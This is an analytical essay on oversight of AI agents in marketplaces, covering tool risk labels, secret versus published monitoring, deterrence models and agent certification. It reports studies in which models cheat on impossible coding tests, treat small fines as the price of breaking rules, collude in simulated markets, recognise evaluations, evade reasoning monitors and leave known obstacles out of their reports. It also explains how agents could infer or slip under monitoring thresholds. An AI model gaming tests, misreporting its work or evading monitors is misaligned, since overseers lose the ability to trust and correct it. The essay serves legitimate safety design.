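- a label on each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10";
- both the instruction and the labels;
- a control, in which the labels gave typical response times instead.

In the table, "early use" means the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones. "Safe completion" means it finished the task without using any broad tool.

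| Model | Early use, no information | Early use, labels | Safe completion, no information | Safe completion, labels | Safe completion, instruction | Safe completion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
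| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels reduced early use of broad tools in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none to begin with, but they mostly just delayed it. For Qwen3.5-397B, later use rose by 15.1 percentage points, which offset most of the fall in early use. In one scenario, this model with only the labels tried each narrow tool once, got three errors and then used a broad tool. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, which worked.

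The instruction alone did at least as well as the combination for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Claude's low completion rates partly reflect caution, since it often stopped after three errors and reported the failure. Llama's low rate of early use is less reassuring. With labels, it completed only 45.2% of tasks by any means, down from 82.0%, because it often called nonexistent tools after an error.

Other details in a tool's description can influence the agent's choice. Labels with response times raised DeepSeek's early use by 12.1 points. In a smaller test of the two Qwen3 models, labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random. The labels therefore don't have to be exact, but an attacker who could change them might steer the agent towards a dangerous tool.

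The experiment used simulated tools, ran each condition once and had no enforcement. Its results support adding tool labels, which take little effort, alongside an instruction and an enforcement point. They give no reason to hide from agents how powerful their tools are.

### The case for a secret oversight design

The argument for secrecy is stronger for monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents a fee for adding redundant text to a shared database, with the fee based on the text's similarity to existing entries. An agent that knew the formula could reword the same text until the fee fell. They also suggest monitoring for sudden increases in transactions between agents, but an agent that knew the threshold could stay just below it.

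Security engineers usually take the opposite approach. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design. Only the key should be secret, because an army can change a key much more easily than a whole system. Saltzer and Schroeder included this idea, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, in their design principles as "open design". They argued that an open design lets many reviewers look for flaws, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

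An operator that monitors agents by checking a random sample of transactions can publish how the monitoring works and keep only the sample secret, much as a cryptographic system keeps only its key secret. This works less well for a fixed threshold, because an agent that knows the threshold can evade it.

Another option is a rule that works even when agents know it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a marketplace that lowers a merchant's reputation when complaints exceed an allowance. A merchant with perfect knowledge could lie just often enough to stay within the allowance. By the paper's calculations, this would cause little harm to consumers, 0.023 on its scale, but the harm would rise to 0.125 if false complaints became four times as common. A language model told to exploit the allowance misjudged it, lied far too often and lost its reputation. Rules that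 penalised every excess complaint contained this merchant better than one that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold, which let through about twice as much. A more capable model might come closer to the perfect strategy, so the calculated figures are the safer guide.

Secrecy also creates problems for people. An owner who puts down a deposit needs to know what would forfeit it, and an auditor can't assess a system without seeing it. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof logs that let overseers trace a harmful outcome back to its cause. They also propose shared records of vulnerabilities and incidents, open only to vetted human overseers and designated monitoring systems. The proposal does not list owners, who would have to pay for a breach.

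### When secret monitoring deters more violations

Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) examines when an authority should announce what it will check. Police can tell drivers which roads they patrol, and a school can tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover. An operator who can monitor only some of what agents do faces the same choice.

Suppose agents can violate the rules through *n* different actions, of which the operator monitors *m*. A violation gains the agent *g*, and the operator catches every violation of a monitored action and imposes a penalty *F*. If agents know how many actions the operator monitors but not which ones, they comply when

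*g* < (*m*/*n*) × *F*.

If they know which ones, they comply on those actions when *g* < *F* and violate the rest freely.

Suppose an operator monitors two of ten actions and sets the penalty at 100. If agents don't know which two are monitored, each violation carries an expected penalty of 20. This deters them from all ten violations if each gains them 15, but from none if each gains them 25. If the operator names the two monitored actions, agents avoid those two whether the gain is 15 or 25.

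The operator could also reveal part of the information by naming seven actions and saying that it monitors two of them. The expected penalty for each of the seven is then 2/7 × 100, or about 28.6, which exceeds both gains.

| Gain from a violation | Actions deterred: secrecy | Actions deterred: two named | Actions deterred: seven named, two monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

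Full secrecy is best when the gain is small, and partial disclosure is best when it is larger. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what an exam requires. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) applies related reasoning to timing, and shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance.

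Secrecy works in this model only if agents have a realistic idea of how much the operator monitors. If they believed it monitored only one action in ten, they would expect a penalty of 10 and would commit all ten violations even for a gain of 15. The operator might therefore publish the amount of monitoring while keeping its location secret.

The location also has to keep changing. An owner with ten agents could have each of them try a different violation. At a gain of 15 each, they would earn 150 and pay 200 in penalties, for a net loss of 50. But the owner would then know which eight actions were safe and could earn 120 in every later round. If the operator picked two new actions at random each round, this knowledge would be worthless.

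The calculation treats all violations as equally harmful. If only two of the ten could do serious damage, such as making payments and deleting records, the operator should monitor those two and announce it.

### Inspections that restaurants could anticipate

Research on people supports keeping the timing of checks secret. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) studied health inspections in Las Vegas, where an inspector often visits several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall. The first restaurant gets little warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske compared each restaurant's results across visits, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants.

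Inspectors gave a restaurant 21% more demerits and cited it for 31% more critical violations (those most directly related to illness or injury) when they inspected it first. The difference was concentrated in problems staff could fix quickly, which suggests that restaurants inspected later used the warning to tidy up.

The health code is public, and restaurants must display their grades. The study therefore supports keeping the timing of inspections secret, but not the rules. It also doesn't measure whether more surprise inspections would improve hygiene on ordinary days. An agent could correct its behaviour much faster than staff can clean a kitchen, and could behave well only when it recognised a check, as some models recognise tests. Continuous logging avoids this problem for the actions the log covers, so surprise matters most for whatever the operator can check only occasionally.

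### Do penalties deter AI agents?

Lazear's model assumes that agents compare the gain from a violation with the expected penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this assumption on twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation covered large purchases, but the cheapest supplier with the relevant environmental certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800.

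Mentioning a small, unlikely fine often reduced compliance. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally, adding a $2,400 fine with a low chance of enforcement cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93% to 40%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 60% to 8%. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with a large, likely one. Some models seem to treat a rule as binding when no penalty is stated, but treat a small penalty as the price of breaking it. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so the figures are imprecise, but the largest changes are too big to be chance.

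These results complicate the case for publishing how much monitoring there is. Truthfully telling agents that checks are rare could encourage violations that saying nothing would have prevented. For models that respond this way, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the prompt.

A simple notice that monitoring exists seems more promising. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks with tests that no correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. One added sentence changed this considerably:

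| Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| none | 22 |
| an AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| a person will review the work | 6 |
| the session is recorded | 6 |
| do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The model remained just as successful on the ordinary versions of the tasks. None of the sentences mentioned a penalty, and the most effective one only stated the rule, so the improvement didn't depend on a threat. Ghosh also told the model, falsely, that one way of running commands was not recorded. The model didn't switch to it for any of the remaining cheats, but there were only four.

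Telling agents a rule is not always enough to make them follow it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two AI-run firms could collude by dividing the products between them. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban made no reliable difference, but a public list of violations and sanctions, with a program to enforce it, reduced the share to 5.6%. This shows that enforcement can work when the rules are public, but the experiment didn't test secret sanctions, so it can't show whether publishing them helped.

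Other experiments found no deterrent effect. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players could each put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot. When players could punish one another, final-round contributions rose by about twelve tokens among humans but fell slightly among AI agents.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) had agents choose memes to post for profit and sometimes removed harmful ones. Agents kept choosing harmful content at elevated rates in the rounds after a removal, and the paper concludes that removals did not deter them. This is weak evidence, because agents that often post harmful memes also have more of them removed. The rounds after a removal could therefore contain more harmful choices even if removals had some deterrent effect. The penalty may also have been too weak, since harmful memes were usually the most profitable and the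 simulation removed only 30% of them.

A market operator therefore can't rely on Lazear's formula alone to set its monitoring. It would need to test different notices and penalties on the models its participants use, and repeat the tests when those models change.

### Telling people but not agents

Explaining the oversight design only to people would meet many of the needs of owners and auditors, but it would be hard to keep the information from agents, because people increasingly use them to read documents and write software. An owner who receives the monitoring rules will probably give them to the agent that has to follow them, and a dishonest owner would do so to help the agent evade them.

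Agents could also learn about monitoring from public documents. *Distributional AGI Safety* lists signals that overseers might watch, including circular transactions and a rapid increase in new tools. An agent with web access could read the paper, and developers may train later models on it. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents reach outside information only through approved gateways, which could block such documents but couldn't remove what a model had learned before it entered the market.

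Agents can also infer the rules and monitoring from how the market behaves. If payments above a secret limit take an extra hour because someone reviews them, agents can work out the limit from the delay. The operator could make the limit harder to infer by delaying some smaller payments at random, but this would also delay honest users' payments. If the market uses a well-known model to judge finished work, an agent's owner could run the same model privately and revise a submission until it passes.

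Random checks are much harder to leak. The operator can choose which transactions to examine after the agents have acted, so no list exists beforehand for anyone to steal or infer.

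## When should an agent need a certificate to make a high-stakes request?

Random checks can deter violations, but they come too late to recover a deleted archive or money that a fraudster has already withdrawn. Tomašev and colleagues want a prior check in high-stakes domains, where actions should be taken only at the request of certified agents with "sufficient security compliance". An agent certificate is a signed statement by an assessor that a given version of an agent met stated requirements. Tomašev and colleagues don't define high-stakes domains or sufficient compliance, so a market operator would have to define both before enforcing the rule.

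### The requester, the acting agent and the action

Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks a payments agent to send 200,000 euros to a new supplier. The rule as written applies to the purchasing agent, which makes the request. If an assessor has found that this agent rarely follows instructions planted in emails, the request is less likely to come from a fraudster. The payments agent needs tests for other faults, such as paying twice after a timeout. Even if both agents hold certificates, those certificates don't show that the company owes this supplier 200,000 euros. A person or a fixed program still has to compare the invoice with the order, and the bank account with a verified record.

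If only the requester needs a certificate, an uncertified agent can also easily get around the rule by asking a certified one to pass on its request. To prevent this, the payment service would have to check every agent that shaped the request, and refuse when it can't identify them. In a market where jobs pass through many agents, this could block a lot of legitimate work.

### Which actions are high-stakes?

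Classifying requests by action is more precise than classifying them by domain. Booking a medical appointment is harmless, for example, while deleting a stationery business's only backup is serious. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Its examples of actions where mistakes have serious consequences include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

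A market could treat a request as high-stakes if it meets any one of these conditions:

- nobody could undo the action in time, and the loss would exceed a set amount;
- the day's total for all agents with the same owner would exceed a limit;
- the action could seriously harm people outside the transaction.

| Request | Can someone undo it? | Scale | Who bears the harm? | High-stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
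| Draft an order | yes | one order | the owner | no |
| Refund 40 euros | usually | one customer | the owner | no |
| Make 5,000 such refunds in an hour | rarely | 200,000 euros | the owner | yes |
| Delete the only copy of a medical record | no | one patient | the patient | yes |
| Email a customer list to a stranger | no | thousands of people | the customers | yes |

Without the daily total, an owner could split one large payment into many small ones. The amounts are a matter of judgement and should probably depend on who would bear the loss, since 10,000 euros is trivial to a bank but could ruin a café.

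Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, deletion is no longer high-stakes and the agent doesn't need a certificate for it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend providing ways to restore earlier versions of a system and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Where an undo period is practical, it is better than a certificate because it works even if the assessor was wrong about the agent. However, it can't reverse a disclosure, such as sending a customer list to a stranger.

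### What a certificate should contain

A certificate that gives its scope only as "the agent" is of little use to anyone relying on it. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, because a vague scope usually leaves out what the buyer will use. The invented certificate below is for the purchasing agent.

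| Entry | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | exact model; hashes of the prompt and software | another model may behave differently |
| Tools | supplier search, orders, payment requests | a new tool allows untested actions |
| Domain | office supplies, up to 250,000 euros an order | skill at purchasing is no evidence about medicine |
| Tests | 2,000 injection attempts, of which 14 succeeded | a bare "pass" would hide the failure rate |
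| Assessor | name, public key and who paid | buyers can judge the assessor's independence |
| Expiry | six months, or any change to the version or tools | the results may no longer apply |

The enforcement point would compare these entries with the agent's registration record and running software. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code, though this proof may not cover a model that another company hosts.

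Tomašev and colleagues would recertify agents periodically as tests improve. When red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) uncovers a vulnerability, they would halt agents' interactions if necessary and recertify the affected agents after a fix. If many agents run the same model, one discovery could suspend a large part of the market at once, so the operator would need a plan for urgent work during that time.

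### How many certified agents would be unsafe?

The answer depends on who applies as well as on the test. Let *u* be the share of applicants that are unsafe, *d* the share of unsafe applicants that the test catches, and *p* the share of safe applicants that pass. The unsafe share of certified agents is then

*u*(1 − *d*) / [*u*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *u*)*p*].

Suppose the test catches 80% of unsafe agents and passes 95% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 applicants.

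| Unsafe share of applicants | Unsafe agents that pass | Safe agents that pass | Unsafe share of certified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 9,025 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 600 | 6,650 | 8.3% |

The test and the certificate are the same in both rows, but a certified agent is more than seven times as likely to be unsafe in the second row.

Repeated attempts let more unsafe agents pass. If applicants can take the test up to three times, and each result is independent of the last, about 49% of unsafe agents eventually pass. If 30% of applicants are unsafe, the unsafe share of certified agents then rises from 8.3% to about 17%. Independence is a pessimistic assumption for an unchanged agent, which would probably fail the same test again. But an owner could keep adjusting the agent until it passed, without fixing the underlying fault. The assessor should therefore record failed attempts and vary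 the test.

### Adverse selection and the price of a certificate

Adverse selection occurs when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell, so the worse sellers come to dominate. Tomašev and colleagues worry that this will happen with AI agents, because safety checks will make careful agents slower and more expensive, and careless ones will undercut them. They propose making safety certificates valuable enough that certified agents can charge more. They concede that this is difficult, because it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

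A premium also attracts unsafe applicants, and a lax assessor will certify them. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied this problem among websites. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of online trust seals at the time, certified sites that met its privacy requirements. Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites using ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated system gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail sent to it. The system also installed programs that the sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

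Among popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe certificate were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without one (13,148 of 528,457). The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman also derives the condition under which a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence:

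Pr(certified | trustworthy) > Pr(certified | untrustworthy).

In the sample, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites held a TRUSTe certificate, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so holding the certificate was a bad sign. These rates depend on both which sites applied and which passed. In the agent example, safe applicants pass 4.75 times as often as unsafe ones, so the certificate would become a bad sign only if unsafe agents were more than 4.75 times as likely to apply as safe ones.

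TRUSTe's checks were much weaker than that. It relied mainly on sites' own assessments and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it refused. Membership also got worse over time. Judged by their later ratings, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that users were slow to notice, so later members benefited from the reputation of the good early ones.

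TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged that SiteAdvisor's ratings covered practices TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. That partly excuses the sites, but it doesn't help users who took the seal as a general sign of honesty.

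BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, about 1%, but with so few sites the advantage wasn't statistically significant. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Strict assessment may be hard to provide in a market with thousands of agents.

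An application fee could discourage unsafe applicants, because they are less likely to pass. Let *w* be the value of the price premium, *c* the fee, and *G* what a dishonest owner could gain by abusing the certificate. With the pass rates above, and leaving aside the cost of making an agent safe, a fee deters dishonest owners without deterring honest ones if

0.2(*w* + *G*) < *c* < 0.95*w*.

If the premium is worth 10,000 euros and owners can gain nothing from abuse, any fee between 2,000 and 9,500 euros deters dishonest owners but not honest ones. If a dishonest owner could gain 40,000 euros from abuse, no fee does this, because that owner would pay up to 10,000 euros and an honest one only 9,500. High-stakes permissions offer the largest gains from abuse, so fees and premiums are least effective for the permissions where the certificate matters most. They also don't deter an honest owner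 who doesn't know that the agent is unsafe.

### What the tests can miss

The 80% detection rate is uncertain. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. A model that handles the first message well may also respond badly by the fifth, so single-message tests can miss gradual manipulation. The Five Eyes agencies add that existing security tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They recommend testing agents with different tools and degrees of autonomy, both with and without other agents present.

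Models can also recognise that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* but goes further than it does, expecting later versions to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but an assessor can't easily rule out that it does. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

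Suppose half of the unsafe agents that the test would normally catch realise they are being tested and behave well. The detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and if 30% of applicants are unsafe, the unsafe share of certified agents rises from 8.3% to about 21%. The assessor would see only a higher pass rate, which could look like progress. Continuous red teaming inside the market, which Tomašev and colleagues also propose, would help if agents couldn't distinguish it from ordinary work.

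Even one developer's models are hard to assess. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that judgement for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

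If an assessor trusts an agent because it isn't capable of much harm, a more capable version needs a new assessment, even if it gives the same answers in the old tests. The agent's certificate should therefore record why the assessor trusts the agent.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review or redacted it, though it redacted nothing. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor of agents would also need access to private evidence, along with access to the running agent and the right to publish a failure.

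### Certificates available in 2026

The most developed scheme specific to agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, says the scheme has 51 requirements in six areas and that the controls depend on what the agent can do. An outside auditor examines the company's controls, and AIUC tests the agent. BSI, which offers the audit, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before certification.

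Many of the tests AIUC-1 requires concern what the agent writes. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists outside tests, run at least every three months, for harmful outputs such as offensive content, high-risk advice and deception, and for answers outside the agent's scope. AIUC-1 also covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions. For the purchasing agent, results on these last two would matter most to a payment service, and much more than whether the agent gives angry replies.

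Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify, and the vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost their insurance business money. This gives AIUC a better incentive than TRUSTe had, but its strength depends on which losses the policies cover.

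According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps applicants prepare by looking for gaps in their controls and helping to close them. This probably makes some agents safer, but it gives AIUC another reason to want them to pass.

Other schemes are broader. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 has shown an auditor how it manages AI, but its purchasing agent may never have been tested. UL, known for product safety marks, certifies AI products after reviewing documents such as architecture diagrams and source code. According to AI CERTs, the UL certificate lasts three years, with annual visits, and changes to the product can lead to suspension. An AI agent could change a lot in three years, so the certificate's value would depend on how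 reliably UL learns of changes.

### Low-risk use, human approval and liability

The Five Eyes agencies take a stricter position than Tomašev and colleagues. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also want safeguards to stop an agent approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier ones. They cite the risks of excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour, closely connected components and unclear accountability, and say that security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. They add that gaps in current testing methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If that is right, a certificate is weak grounds for letting an agent do anything irreversible.

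The case against the advice is that many useful tasks carry some risk and companies already use agents for them. Microsoft's agents, for example, help run the equipment in its data centres, although they can't change it directly. An outright ban would also give up the benefits of careful agents because of careless ones. The agencies do allow for change, since they recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages. A certificate could be one condition for moving to the next stage, along with a record of good work in the previous one.

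Human approval can check whether a particular payment is right, which certification does not. But human approval doesn't scale well. If each review takes two minutes, one person can handle 240 requests in an eight-hour day, so 10,000 daily requests would need 42 people. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

Frequent requests also lead people to approve without reading. The coding-agent users who approved 93% of requests may often have been right, though, since most requests are presumably harmless. An approver who relies on the agent's account may also lack important facts. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. The approver therefore needs trusted records as well as the agent's report, and few enough requests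 to examine each one.

Deposits and liability don't require anyone to predict which agents are safe. The owner pays if something goes wrong, so they have a reason to test the agent thoroughly. This works for a mistaken order but poorly for a leaked medical record, which money can't make private again. It also fails if the owner can't pay. A firm with 50,000 euros can't cover a loss of 5 million, so it has little reason to worry about the part it can't pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose insurance for such losses, with premiums that depend on the agent's certified role, and insurers could refuse agents without adequate controls.

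Assessors could be liable as well. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, and Edelman proposed holding certifiers like it liable when they fail to meet a reasonable standard of care. Liability would give assessors a reason to refuse applicants they doubt, but it would also make certificates more expensive.

Certificates seem most useful for actions that could cause serious but recoverable losses and are too numerous for people to review. An order for 20,000 euros of stock might need only a certified agent and an insured owner. If an action could do irreversible harm to outsiders, the agent should also need a person's approval. If nobody has time to examine such a request properly, it is better to follow the Five Eyes advice not to use an agent.

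### What certification would cost

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the AIUC-1 certification process typically takes four to eight weeks. If an owner changed the agent's model every three months and each version needed a full assessment, the newest version would lack a certificate roughly 30–60% of the time. The owner could keep running the old version, but it might have a security flaw that the new one fixes. A quicker procedure would retest the agent's behaviour after each change and review company policies in an annual audit.

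The expense would fall hardest on small developers. A 20,000-euro assessment would add 2 cents to each request for an agent that handled a million requests, and 2 euros for one that handled 10,000. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure requirements to take account of a developer's size, and they separately warn against letting a few companies gain too much market power. An easier test for small firms would attract unsafe agents, so it would be better to subsidise the fee and keep the test the same.

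Certificates may also lead people to trust agents too much. eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal on its main registration page, where new users had little reason to ask what the seal covered. In an agent market, an operator might drop the checks on recipients and amounts because every requester has a certificate. Even in the favourable example, where 5% of applicants were unsafe, 100 unsafe agents held certificates, and those checks might be the only thing stopping them from making a harmful payment.
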